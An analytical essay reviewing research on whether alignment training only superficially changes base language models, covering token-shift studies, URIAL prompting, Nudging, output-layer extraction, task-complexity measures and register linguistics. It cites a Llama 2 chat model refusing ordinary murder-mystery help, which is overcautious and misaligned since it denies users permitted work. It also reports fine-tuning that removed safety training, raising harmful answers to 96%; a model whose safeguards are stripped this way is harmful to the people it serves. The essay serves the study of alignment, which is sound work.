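The differences between base and chat models shrink over the course of an answer, which is consistent with two explanations. If alignment had changed only the greeting, the differences would be largest at the start and then fade. The same would happen if it had changed the decision to help, because that decision usually comes early and the later words follow from it. Researchers have found that safety training acts most strongly on the first few tokens of an answer.

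Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Prefix Text as a Yarn*, found a case in which one token determined what followed. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a standard set of instructions and compared it with the base model on translation. When asked to translate English into Ukrainian, the base model often continued in English. When the researchers supplied the first token of the fine-tuned model's translation, the base model's next choice usually matched the fine-tuned model's. When their top choices differed, the fine-tuned model's token was still among the base model's top 20 in 90.8% of cases.

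Zhan and colleagues call the effect of the fine-tuning "somewhat superficial". That seems right about the model's ability to translate, but without that first token, the user often gets no translation.

### "Cannot" and "sorry"

Lin and colleagues classify safety disclaimers as stylistic, along with discourse markers and transitional words. They also write that models learn tokens like "However", "Instead" and "sorry" to avoid generating harmful or inaccurate information. This second claim describes the model's behavior rather than its style, because rewording a refusal does not turn it into help.

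"However" is harder to classify because a list of frequently shifted words doesn't show how each word was used. It can be an ordinary transition in an essay about solar power, or it can introduce a refusal, as in "I'm sorry to hear that. However, I cannot assist with that request."

Of the 1,000 test instructions, 200 came from collections of malicious requests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The averages combine these with 800 ordinary ones. The shift at the first few positions for the 200 alone would be more useful, because a change in conduct would show up there. Both models would try to help with the ordinary questions anyway, so most of the changes there are unsurprisingly in the wording.

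### URIAL: an assistant from a prompt

If the base model already has everything except the style, a good prompt should be enough to make it an assistant. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt and called the method URIAL. The prompt contains instructions, adapted from those of Llama 2's chat model, and three sample questions with answers. Each answer has a chatbot's usual greeting and friendly close, and two have numbered lists. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and does not change the model's weights.

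The researchers compared URIAL with three simpler ways of prompting a base model: a bare template, a few plainly written examples, and examples a search program picked for their similarity to the question. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated the answers to the 800 ordinary instructions on five qualities, such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT rated the answers to the other 200 for safety.

| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six scores |
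|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, bare template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B base, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama 2 7B base, retrieved examples | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B base, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
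| Llama 2 70B chat | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, the two stronger base models scored higher on average than their chat versions. People who compared 100 pairs of answers called most of them ties (71% for Mistral and 75% for Llama 2 70B). When they had a preference, they chose the URIAL answer about twice as often as the chat model's.

On the 200 malicious and provocative prompts, base models with URIAL were almost as safe as their chat versions, and Mistral's base model was safer. This is the study's best evidence for the strong form of the register thesis, that a base model makes the same choices as a chat model given the right context.

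But the prompt specifies how the base model should behave as well as how it should write. Its instructions forbid harmful, unethical and illegal content and allow the model to decline controversial topics. One of the three sample questions asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and the sample answer refuses.

The sample refusal doesn't seem to be essential. Llama 2 70B still scored 4.88 for safety when its prompt kept the instructions but included only one example, about renewable energy. The written rules were apparently enough to keep its answers safe. Examples of an assistant at work were apparently not enough, at least for the 7B model, which was nearly as helpful as the chat model when given retrieved examples but scored only 2.17 for safety.

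The 2.17 doesn't prove that the base model lacks the chat model's caution, because the researchers ran the chat models with their recommended instructions, and Llama 2's include safety rules. A fair test would give both models the same examples and no rules about conduct. When both had rules, their safety scores were close, so on this evidence a base model will mostly refuse when told to. The scores don't show whether it refuses as often as the chat model without being told to.

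One of the study's examples does show a difference in conduct, even though the two models' prompts had much the same safety instructions. A user asked for a great twist for a murder mystery. Llama 2 70B chat said it could not promote harmful or illegal activities, "including murder mysteries", and suggested a scavenger hunt or a creative writing workshop. The base model with URIAL offered ten twists. Lin and colleagues chose this example to show that chat models can be overly sensitive, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

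In another example, someone asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name. Mistral 7B Instruct answered "No", while the base model with URIAL answered "Yes" and correctly named Meta. Lin and colleagues think the chat model forgot the fact during fine-tuning. Perhaps it did, but fine-tuning may instead have made it more likely to start with "No", and the rest of the answer then stayed consistent with that. Either way, the training changed more than the tone of the answer.

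URIAL also did worse outside the original test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested it on MT-Bench, a standard set of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, base models with URIAL came close to their official chat versions, but only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both from the original study, matched them. On the second turn, the base models did significantly worse, perhaps because URIAL's prompt contains only single-turn conversations. LIMA had a similar weakness until 30 dialogues were added to its training data.

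### Nudging: a few words from a small chat model

If a base model and a chat model differ at only a few positions, the base model could write most of an answer, with help only at those positions. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) describes such a system. A large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A much smaller chat model then supplies one word, and the base model continues.

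The system works because a base model tends to give its top token a low probability at the positions where its chat version would disagree with it. In Llama 2 70B's answers to grade-school math problems, the two disagreed more than 90% of the time when that probability was below 10%. A threshold of 50% caught over 80% of the disagreements while flagging only 11% of all positions.

When the Llama 2 7B chat model supplied some of the tokens in the 70B base model's answers, the base model's average score across eleven benchmarks rose from 33.8% to 57.9%, slightly above the 70B chat model's 56.7%. With the same help from the smallest OLMo chat model, the larger OLMo base model scored 40.8%, compared with 39.2% for the larger chat model. With Gemma 2, the assisted base model scored 70.3%, below the larger chat model's 74.4%. The small chat models supplied about 10% of the tokens.

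This strongly supports the view that alignment changes few tokens, but it doesn't show that those tokens matter only for style. In one problem, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a team and 26 of them get called back. On its own, the Llama 2 70B base model immediately answered that 21 were not called back. A smaller chat model then supplied "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's". These phrases are filler by themselves, but with them the base model worked through the problem in steps and got the right answer, 17.

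Given only an instruction to join the last letters of words, the Gemma 2 27B base model scored 6.7% and the 2B chat model scored 4.7%, but together they scored 86%. The small model cannot have been supplying the answers, since it scored so low alone. It seems to have got the large model to start working on the problem.

By "alignment", Fei and colleagues mostly mean following instructions rather than having human values. One of their tests did include harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the nudged models safer than the base models and about as safe as the chat models. But the words that made them safer came from a model that had been through alignment training, so the result can't show that the base models would have been careful without them.

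The invented example also shows where Nudging could fail. The base model in the example gives "Sure" a probability of 70%, far above the threshold, so the small chat model would not choose the first word. The system would go on to help the user read the messages.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Lin and colleagues compared finished models, so they couldn't separate the effects of different kinds of training. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to models trained on reasoning and math problems with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each problem several times and learns from its better attempts.

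| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The figures for supervised fine-tuning are close to those from 2023, although the models, data and training purpose all differed. The starting models here could already follow instructions and reason, so this isn't strictly a comparison with a base model.

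The two methods also shifted different words. Supervised fine-tuning shifted words such as "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm", which Zhang and colleagues trace partly to the phrasing of the training examples. GRPO shifted words like "count", "sum" and "operation". *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on math. Reinforcement learning mostly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning shifted many kinds of words, including some irrelevant to the task.

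The share of shifted tokens does not reliably measure how much training has changed a model. In Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning shifted one token in 18 and GRPO shifted one in 500, but GRPO produced the larger improvement on a test made from the same kind of problems as the training data. The score rose from 41.2% to 44.5% with supervised fine-tuning and to 52.2% with GRPO.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, directly tested how much a few tokens can matter. They compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning on math. The token distribution was almost the same as the base model's at more than 98% of positions in one version and more than 83% in the other. The differences were largest at the beginning of an answer, with a smaller rise at the end.

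The researchers then had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students. Wherever the two models' distributions differed by more than a set amount, they took the next token from the trained model. For the less heavily changed version of the trained model, replacing about 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the total, raised the base model's accuracy from about 8% to 25%, which matched the trained model's. When the trained model wrote the solution and the base model supplied about 29 of the tokens, accuracy fell back to about 8%. The more heavily changed version needed more replacements, but replacing 10% of the tokens or less was enough to move accuracy between 8% and 44%.

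Most of these decisive changes would count as marginal or unshifted in Lin and colleagues' scheme, like "Sorry" in the invented example. Even at positions where the distributions clearly differed, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time in one version and more than 90% in the other.

Studies disagree somewhat about where reinforcement learning makes its changes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a model's uncertainty at each token of a math solution and how far training had moved that token's probability. The less certain half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the total change, and the least certain 5% for about half of it. This fits Fei and colleagues' findings and is to be expected, since a model that is nearly certain of the next token rarely samples an alternative that training could reward. Meng and colleagues found the same tendency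 in the less heavily changed of two versions, but in the other, training had also overturned some of the base model's confident choices.

None of these reinforcement learning experiments measured refusals, flattery or deception, but researchers could make the same swaps on harmful requests and count refusals instead of right answers. The kind of tokens swapped may be the detail hardest to reconcile with the register thesis. Meng and colleagues report that the base model's replacements were mostly plausible, and that a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the originals. Someone sorting the swaps into style and content would probably have put many of them under style, yet about 30 were enough to undo all the gains from training.

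## Two attempts to measure how superficial the change is

Sorting changed tokens into style and content depends on the sorter's judgment. Two groups have tried to define "superficial" without reading the words. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the part of the network that has to change. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who defended the superficial alignment hypothesis against LIMA's critics, define it by the number of bits the change takes.

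### A new output layer on an old network

A language model produces each token in two steps. Its transformer layers, usually several dozen of them, turn the text so far into a list of numbers h. A single matrix W, the output layer, then turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the token distribution:

scores = W h.

The output layer has access to the earlier words only through h, so the transformer layers must connect one part of a question with another or calculate a sum.

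Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can acquire through "simple token restyling", without any change in how it relates tokens to one another. The rest they call deep knowledge. To isolate the superficial part of a chat model's training, they freeze the base model's transformer layers and add an adjustable matrix ΔW to its output layer:

new scores = (W + ΔW) h.

They then train only ΔW to bring the base model's token distribution as close as possible to the chat model's, measured by the KL divergence at each position. They chose to train on the chat model's outputs, a method called distillation, because ordinary fine-tuning on outside text could have added knowledge that the chat model never had.

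The researchers took the training questions from four standard test sets and tested the models on other questions from the same sets. GSM8K supplied the math problems. A classifier scored the toxicity of answers on ToxiGen, and GPT rated the harm in each answer on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 1 to 5. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true, and the researchers counted those that were both true and informative.

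| Model | Math correct | Toxicity | Answers rated 5 for harm | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| with new output layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| with new output layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B base | 22.4% | 0.86 | 92% | 33% |
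| with new output layer | 27.7% | 0.00 | 12% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 44.0% | 0.00 | 6% | 75% |
| Qwen 3B base | 63.8% | 0.81 | 29% | 40% |
| with new output layer | 67.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 65% |
| Qwen 3B Instruct | 72.3% | 0.00 | 0% | 74% |

For the two Llama models together, the new output layer accounts for all of the chat models' improvement on safety and toxicity, 78% of the improvement on truthfulness and 58% of the improvement on math. The safety result is largely similar in the other model families, but the output layer accounts for less of the math improvement, about 25% for Mistral and 38% for Qwen.

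In one of the math problems, Toula buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55. The Llama base model adds 68, 80 and 55 and answers $203. With the new output layer, it starts with "To find the total cost" and correctly works out $204, $160 and $330, but adds them up to $894. The chat model gets the correct total, $694. As in the Nudging experiments, a better opening was enough to make the base model multiply, but the new layer didn't fix the addition. In another problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the base model with the new layer writes a tidy explanation that leaves out "three times a week".

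Chen and colleagues also measured the remaining difference from the chat model at each position in an answer. The new output layer removed nearly all of the difference in the first ten or so tokens, where the base and chat models differ most, but less of it later in the answer.

### Why refusals come out as superficial

Of the four things Chen and colleagues tested, safety is the closest to what people mean by a model's values, and it was the most superficial by their measure. Someone who holds the register thesis could take this as confirmation that a chat model's caution is only a surface change to the base model.

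But the method separates changes a new output layer can make from changes it can't, which is not the same as separating style from conduct. A new output layer can turn "Sure" into "I cannot", a change in conduct, as easily as it can turn "But" into "However", a change in style. Chen and colleagues' term "restyling" covers both.

The safety result does show that the base model's h already contains enough information to trigger a refusal in the right places, at least on these test sets. The model doesn't have to work out anything new about a harmful request to decline it. Arithmetic is different, because the right digit has to be computed before any output layer can pick it. A bank clerk who used to take bribes and now turns them down could already recognize a bribe, and has learned nothing new about banking or bribery. Most people would still say that the clerk's dispositions had changed,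 although the change would be superficial by Chen and colleagues' definition.

Their own comparison with LIMA fits poorly with the view that safety is part of the assistant's style. After fine-tuning on LIMA's thousand examples, Llama 2 7B gave answers with the maximum harm rating to 84% of the AdvBench requests, up from 66% for the base model. If caution came with the assistant's manner, the figure should have fallen. The model had probably become better at doing what it was asked.

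The safety test is also easy. Every AdvBench request is harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. None of the four tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The AdvBench requests are openly harmful, whereas a model's caution matters most when the harm is hard to spot or only emerges halfway through a task.

Chen and colleagues found two practical uses for the extracted layer. They first trained a variant that takes the base model's scores for its most likely next tokens as input instead of h, so that it fits any model with the same vocabulary. A matrix extracted from the 7B chat model cut the 13B base model's rate of maximally harmful answers from 80% to 0%. They also fine-tuned the 7B chat model on data that earlier researchers had used to break its safety training, which raised its rate of such answers from 0% to 96%. Attaching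 the extracted matrix lowered the rate to 8%, with hardly any loss on a test of general knowledge, while URIAL's prompt lowered it only to 93%.

When a base model is given such an attachment, the harmful answers return as soon as someone removes it, because the model underneath hasn't changed. That may not be true of the Llama 2 chat model that Chen and colleagues copied. Its developers didn't train an attachment, and their training could change every layer. The experiment shows only that an attachment could produce the same answers on these questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, similarly argues that studies tracing refusals to a few components of a network suggest that some refusal behaviour is modular, but not that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

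### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reject the idea that superficial knowledge has to be something a linear output layer can pick up. They define superficiality through the length of computer programs. A task T consists of a set of possible inputs, such as grade-school math problems, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a score of δ is the length of the shortest program P that does at least that well:

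C(T at δ) = min { length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ }.

A program that solves 90% of grade-school math problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to parse English, plan the steps and do the sums. It could be much shorter if it were allowed to call on a language model. If θ stands for the model's weights, the conditional complexity is

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }.

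The length of θ doesn't count toward C(T at δ | θ). The difference between the two complexities is the information the model contains about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that, for many tasks of practical interest, C(T at δ) is high but C(T at δ | θ) is low when θ is a pre-trained model. They don't set a threshold for "low", and instead plot the score against the program length.

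The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, and is also uncomputable, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. Researchers can only write short programs and test how well they perform, so every published figure is an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have no useful estimate of C(T at δ) without a model, so they can't calculate how much information a model contains about a task.

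They wrote their programs in Python and counted the script and any data it needs towards a program's length, but not the standard libraries. They kept the programs short in three ways.

- It can contain a few training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. The model itself helps to compress the examples. Text that the model predicts well takes few bits to store, since a token with probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
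- It can contain a small set of trained weights, called an adapter, and add them to the model. Each number normally takes 16 bits.
- It can contain a compressed prompt, either a few examples or something like URIAL's instructions with examples, and put it in front of every question.

Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones, and adapters for the longest. Earlier writers had used each method in a separate argument that alignment is superficial, and putting all three on one scale is a real advance.

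The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, and their base versions scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The script for a prompting program takes up 3,704 bits on its own, so if this program used a prompt, the prompt added only about 650 bits. Reaching the 78.4% mentioned earlier took about 151 kilobytes, the size of one ordinary photograph in an image dataset. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. The models needed larger programs, slightly over 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on IFEval, the standard test of following precise instructions such as writing only in lowercase.

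Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried Chen and colleagues' method on Olmo 3 7B. Training the output layer alone produced programs that were long and scored poorly. This isn't surprising, because an output layer is big. The one in Llama 2 7B has a row of 4,096 numbers for each of 32,000 tokens, or about 131 million numbers in total.

### Before and after post-training

One experiment compares models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program the researchers attached to it. After pre-training, it reached 67.6% with the best program. But the best programs were long, at about 600 kilobytes for math and 3 megabytes for IFEval. Pre-trained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best math score, 58.4%. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference to either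 model, and SmolLM3's best math score rose to 82.8%.

This result can support either side. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret it as showing that the ability was already accessible after pre-training and that post-training only made it easier to access, which supports the view that alignment is superficial. A critic can reply that an ability was not readily accessible if it took a gigabyte-sized program to bring out, and that shortening the program by several orders of magnitude is a large change for a process that supposedly affects mostly format.

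However, the critic's numbers are less reliable than they look. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights, which take up roughly 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the longest program was probably just a complete new set of weights from full fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate elsewhere that the whole math training set compresses to only about 4 megabytes, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should be far shorter. Their data-based programs evidently didn't score quite as well, but the reported lengths are only upper bounds, so they don't show that gaining the last few points requires gigabytes.

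The other side's case has problems too. The post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect. They also count only the first stage of training as pre-training. After that stage, SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens in what they call mid-training, then on 37.5 billion tokens in post-training. If their pre-trained model is from the end of the first stage, as it is in their other experiments, some of the change they credit to post-training may have happened during mid-training.

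The base model's limit must be higher than 58.4%, because the post-trained weights are themselves a program of about 6 gigabytes, and they score 82.8%. The researchers' search for good programs did not find this one.

### A small change can be a deep one

Neither group set out to measure dispositions, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues' three tasks contain no choice between helping and refusing or between honesty and deception. Their definition could cover such choices because it allows any rule for scoring outputs. Suppose the task is to refuse AdvBench's requests. A program that prints "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" gets a perfect score without a language model, so the task's complexity is already tiny and a pre-trained model can't reduce it by much.

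A more sensible task would mix harmful and harmless requests and reward the model for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the rest. The hard part is telling the two apart, and the program can use the model's weights for that. It then only has to add the rule "if harmful, refuse; otherwise help", which is exactly as long as the opposite rule, "if harmful, help; otherwise refuse". The two opposite dispositions would therefore have nearly the same task complexity. The measure reflects how hard it is to get the information a disposition depends on, here whether a request is harmful, but not how the model acts on it.

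Something like this happened by accident at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early experiment in preference training, in which people rated a model's continuations of a text. The objective was the usual r − β × KL, in which the KL term kept the model's English natural. While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. By itself this would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so that the training in effect maximized

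−r − β × KL.

The model still wrote natural English, but training now optimized it for the lowest possible ratings. Raters were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out after it finished.

The faulty training program was almost the same length as the correct one. The sign was flipped in the code, not in the model, and it took a full training run to turn that change into different weights. But task complexity measures program length, so by that measure the two models were about equally far from the GPT-2 they started from.

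A small change is therefore not always a shallow one. A change is small if it takes few bits to specify, given the model. It is shallow if it leaves the model's inner workings alone or, in the sense that matters for dispositions, if it leaves the model's behavior alone. Chen and colleagues' new output layer is a large change made only at the network's output. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a small change inside the network. The team took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, and used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. These numbers control how far the weight matrices inside the transformer layers move in a few directions fixed at random beforehand. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues attribute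 the difference to the fact that supervised fine-tuning has to absorb every detail of the example answers, while a reward carries little information beyond what matters for the task.

A toy model by Donoway and colleagues helps explain how so little information can change behavior so much. If a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, a single example that fits only one of them removes all ten bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if the example's label is only a yes or a no. The rule then determines the answer in every future case. If post-training mainly selects one of the base model's characters, as Marks and colleagues propose, a few bits may be enough.

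Researchers can also check directly how deep a change goes. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on true-or-false judgments about negated statements, such as "City X is not in country Y." A probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations, separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models, yet several of those models answered badly. Laubrock scored the answers with d′, which is zero for guessing and negative when a model tends to mistake true statements for false ones and vice versa. The base version of the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus scored −0.88, and supervised fine-tuning raised its score to 4.54, the maximum.

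To find where the repair occurred, Laubrock built hybrids with the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. A hybrid with the first 12 layers from the fine-tuned Apertus and the rest from the base model gave fully repaired answers. The repair disappeared when the first 16 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one. So fine-tuning had made the decisive change in the lower half of the network, far from the output layer.

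This exposes a weakness in Chen and colleagues' method, which measures what a change to the last layer could reproduce rather than what training changed. The probe could already detect the truth from the base model's activations at the position where the answer begins, so a new output layer could probably have repaired the answers too. The method would then have classed the repair as superficial, even though the actual training corrected the answers in a different way.

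Laubrock largely agrees with the superficial alignment hypothesis about what models represent, finding that post-training mostly changed how a model turns its representations into an answer. But that change could make answers much better or much worse. In another experiment, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to the training data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. Judging texts is different from choosing how to treat people, but giving the opposite answer to the one a model represents as true is at least a matter of conduct.

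A measure better suited to dispositions would start from what a model chooses and find out how hard it is to make it choose otherwise. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) has one, for choices between two options. If a model picks option B with probability p, the push needed to bring it to even odds is

d(½ ‖ p) = −½ ln(4p(1 − p)),

the KL divergence between a coin toss and the model's present habit. It is zero at p = ½ and grows without limit as p approaches 1. A base version of Llama preferred B in 10 of 20 scenarios, and in those it took an average push of only 0.029 to reach even odds. The instruction-tuned version preferred B in 19 of the 20. In seven of these it picked B every time, and in the other twelve the average push needed was 0.58, about twenty times as much. With 20 scenarios this is a small study, but it measures both which way a model leans and how firmly, and neither an output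 layer nor a program length can do that.

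## Measuring the assistant's writing as a register

The register thesis takes the term "register" from linguistics. Some linguists think that changing register means saying the same thing in different words, and others think that it also changes what a person says. The claim that the assistant persona is only a register is much weaker under the second definition. Linguists have spent decades counting the features that distinguish registers, and some have now counted them in language models' writing.

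### Four accounts of register

Michael Halliday, a British linguist, helped bring the term *register* into general use in the 1960s. According to the encyclopedia article *Register (sociolinguistics)*, Halliday's group wanted to separate variation by user from variation by use. A Glasgow accent is variation by user, while the difference between how the same Glaswegian writes a court filing and a message to a sister is variation by use. *Halliday’s model of register revisited and explored* explains that Halliday described situations through field (what is going on), tenor (how the people involved stand to each other) and mode (the part that language plays, including whether they speak or write). In a letter from one doctor to another, the field is a patient's treatment, the tenor is that of two professionals, and the mode is a written report.

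For Halliday, a register consists of meanings as well as words. A weather forecast, for example, has many ways to say how likely rain is but hardly any ways to apologize. *Progress and tensions in modelling register as a semantic configuration* quotes his definition of a register as a "configuration of semantic resources" that people in a culture associate with a type of situation. Matthiessen, who works in the same tradition, defines register variation as variation in meaning according to the context of use.

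In 1988 the American linguist Douglas Biber measured 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in texts from 23 registers and looked for features whose frequencies rise and fall together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in fiction and rare in legal contracts, because a story mostly reports what other people did. Biber argued that features occur together because they serve the same kind of situation.

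William Labov, a founder of modern sociolinguistics, studied different ways of saying the same thing. In the 1960s he listened to how staff in New York department stores pronounced "fourth floor". The meaning is the same with or without the r's, but New Yorkers heard a difference in social standing. Labov studied more than register, but people who call the assistant's manner "only" a register seem to mean roughly that it is another way of saying the same thing.

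Asif Agha, a linguistic anthropologist, studies how a way of speaking comes to signal a kind of person, which Agha calls enregisterment. Agha and Frog's *Registers of Communication* (2015) gives an example from Copenhagen, where schoolchildren distinguish "integrated" speech from "street" speech. Integrated speech has polite phrases, standard word order and a high pitch, and signals wealth, authority and academic skill. Street speech has slang, swearing and words from languages such as Turkish and Arabic, and signals toughness, though a child who uses it may not be tough. Pupils use integrated speech with teachers and street speech with friends.

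### Registers that change what people say

Only Labov's account defines register as a matter of surface, because it counts two pronunciations as variants only if they mean the same thing. Such variants may be in the minority. Lüdeling, Szucsich and colleagues (2024), in *Register*, summarize four years of work by a large German research group, which found register differences at every level of language, from fine details of pronunciation to the structure of whole texts. In many cases, perhaps most, the alternatives differed in logical as well as social meaning.

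Hedging is one such case. In a chapter of the book edited by Agha and Frog, Susanna Shore compares "Turku is the capital of Finland" with versions that use "must be" or "could be". The flat statement treats the matter as settled, while the other two leave it open to discussion. (The capital is Helsinki.) So when an assistant learns to write "could be", it learns a phrase that is typical of its register and also makes a weaker claim.

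A register can include how a speaker treats people. Agha discusses research by Kapitolina Fedorova on how Russians talk to foreigners. Near the Chinese border, Russians often used impolite pronouns and direct commands with Chinese people. Russians spoke to Western visitors slowly and formally, with unusually correct grammar, and those in the border region did the same when Europeans came. An editor could replace the pronouns, but giving someone orders is also a way of treating them.

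The assistant persona could be a register in Halliday's or Agha's sense even if training has changed more than the model's wording, contrary to the strong form of the register thesis. A pharmacist's register includes warnings about side effects, and an assistant's could include refusals. These are part of a register because they vary with the situation. Lüdeling and colleagues define register as variation within one person, and Halliday's speakers have a range of varieties to choose from. One can test whether the assistant's way of writing is a register by putting the model in a different situation and seeing whether its writing changes.

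### Scoring a text on six dimensions

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 500 samples of recent British English, including fiction, journalism and academic writing. They had each model continue the first 500 words of each sample, then compared the style of its continuation with that of what the human author wrote next. They also ran the test in Czech.

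A program counted Biber's 67 features in each text. Biber had found that these features form six groups, called dimensions. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature counts. This method is called multidimensional analysis.

| Dimension | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, like a chat between friends | Informational, like a report |
| 2 | Narrative | Not narrative |
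| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation, like "over there" | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract information | Non-abstract information |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, as in speech | Tightly integrated |

Human authors don't keep to one style either. On dimension 1, the later parts of the human texts scored 1.5 points lower on average than the openings. Milička and colleagues therefore measured each model's shift against the variation within human texts:

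b = average of (human score − model score) / SE.

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human texts. A positive b means that the model scored lower than the human authors. The overall distance B combines the six values in the way that Pythagoras's theorem combines the sides of a triangle:

B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²).

Suppose there are 400 texts. On dimension 1, the human continuations average −4 and the model's average −10. If the difference between the two parts of a human text has a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of its average is 10/√400 = 0.5, so b is 6/0.5 = 12. On dimension 3, the human continuations average 1 and the model's average −3. If the standard deviation of the difference is 5, the standard error is 0.25, so b is 4/0.25 = 16. If the model matches the humans on the other four dimensions, B = √(12² + 16²) = 20.

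These numbers look huge partly because there are so many texts. With 1,600 texts, the same gaps would give a b of 24 and 32, although readers would notice no bigger difference. A large b shows that a shift is real, but judging its size requires measuring the gap in standard deviations. In the invented example, the gap on dimension 1 is a moderate 0.6 standard deviations. The worst models in the English test had a B slightly above 40. With 500 texts, that is roughly 1.8 standard deviations over all six dimensions, so their style was clearly different.

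### Base models and chat models continue the same texts

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human authors. The same model drifted from George W. Bush to an internet gambling law in Lambert's example, but its tendency to continue a text in the same style was what this test required. It was about as far from the human continuations as the two parts of the human texts were from each other. OpenAI's davinci-002, the oldest base model in the study, also did well, especially on dimension 3, where most other models failed. It still differed significantly from the human authors on dimensions 1, 2 and 4.

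Most models moved towards informational prose, explicit reference and less abstract information. They hardly moved on the narrative dimension or on dimension 6. Milička and colleagues call such shared tendencies "stylistic attractors".

One sample comes from a memoir about the word "hope" and how the narrator used to say "Hope so!" as an advance apology. In Llama's continuation, the narrator wants to avoid "expecting anything solid or firm". GPT-4.5 wrote about "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" that is "brave, grounding, life-giving", and Milička and colleagues point out the many adjectives. The plot differs too, since GPT-4.5 gave the narrator a husband called Derek with a persistent cough. The feature counts can't separate changes in wording from changes in plot. For example, a story with fewer people in it will contain fewer third-person pronouns, however it is worded.

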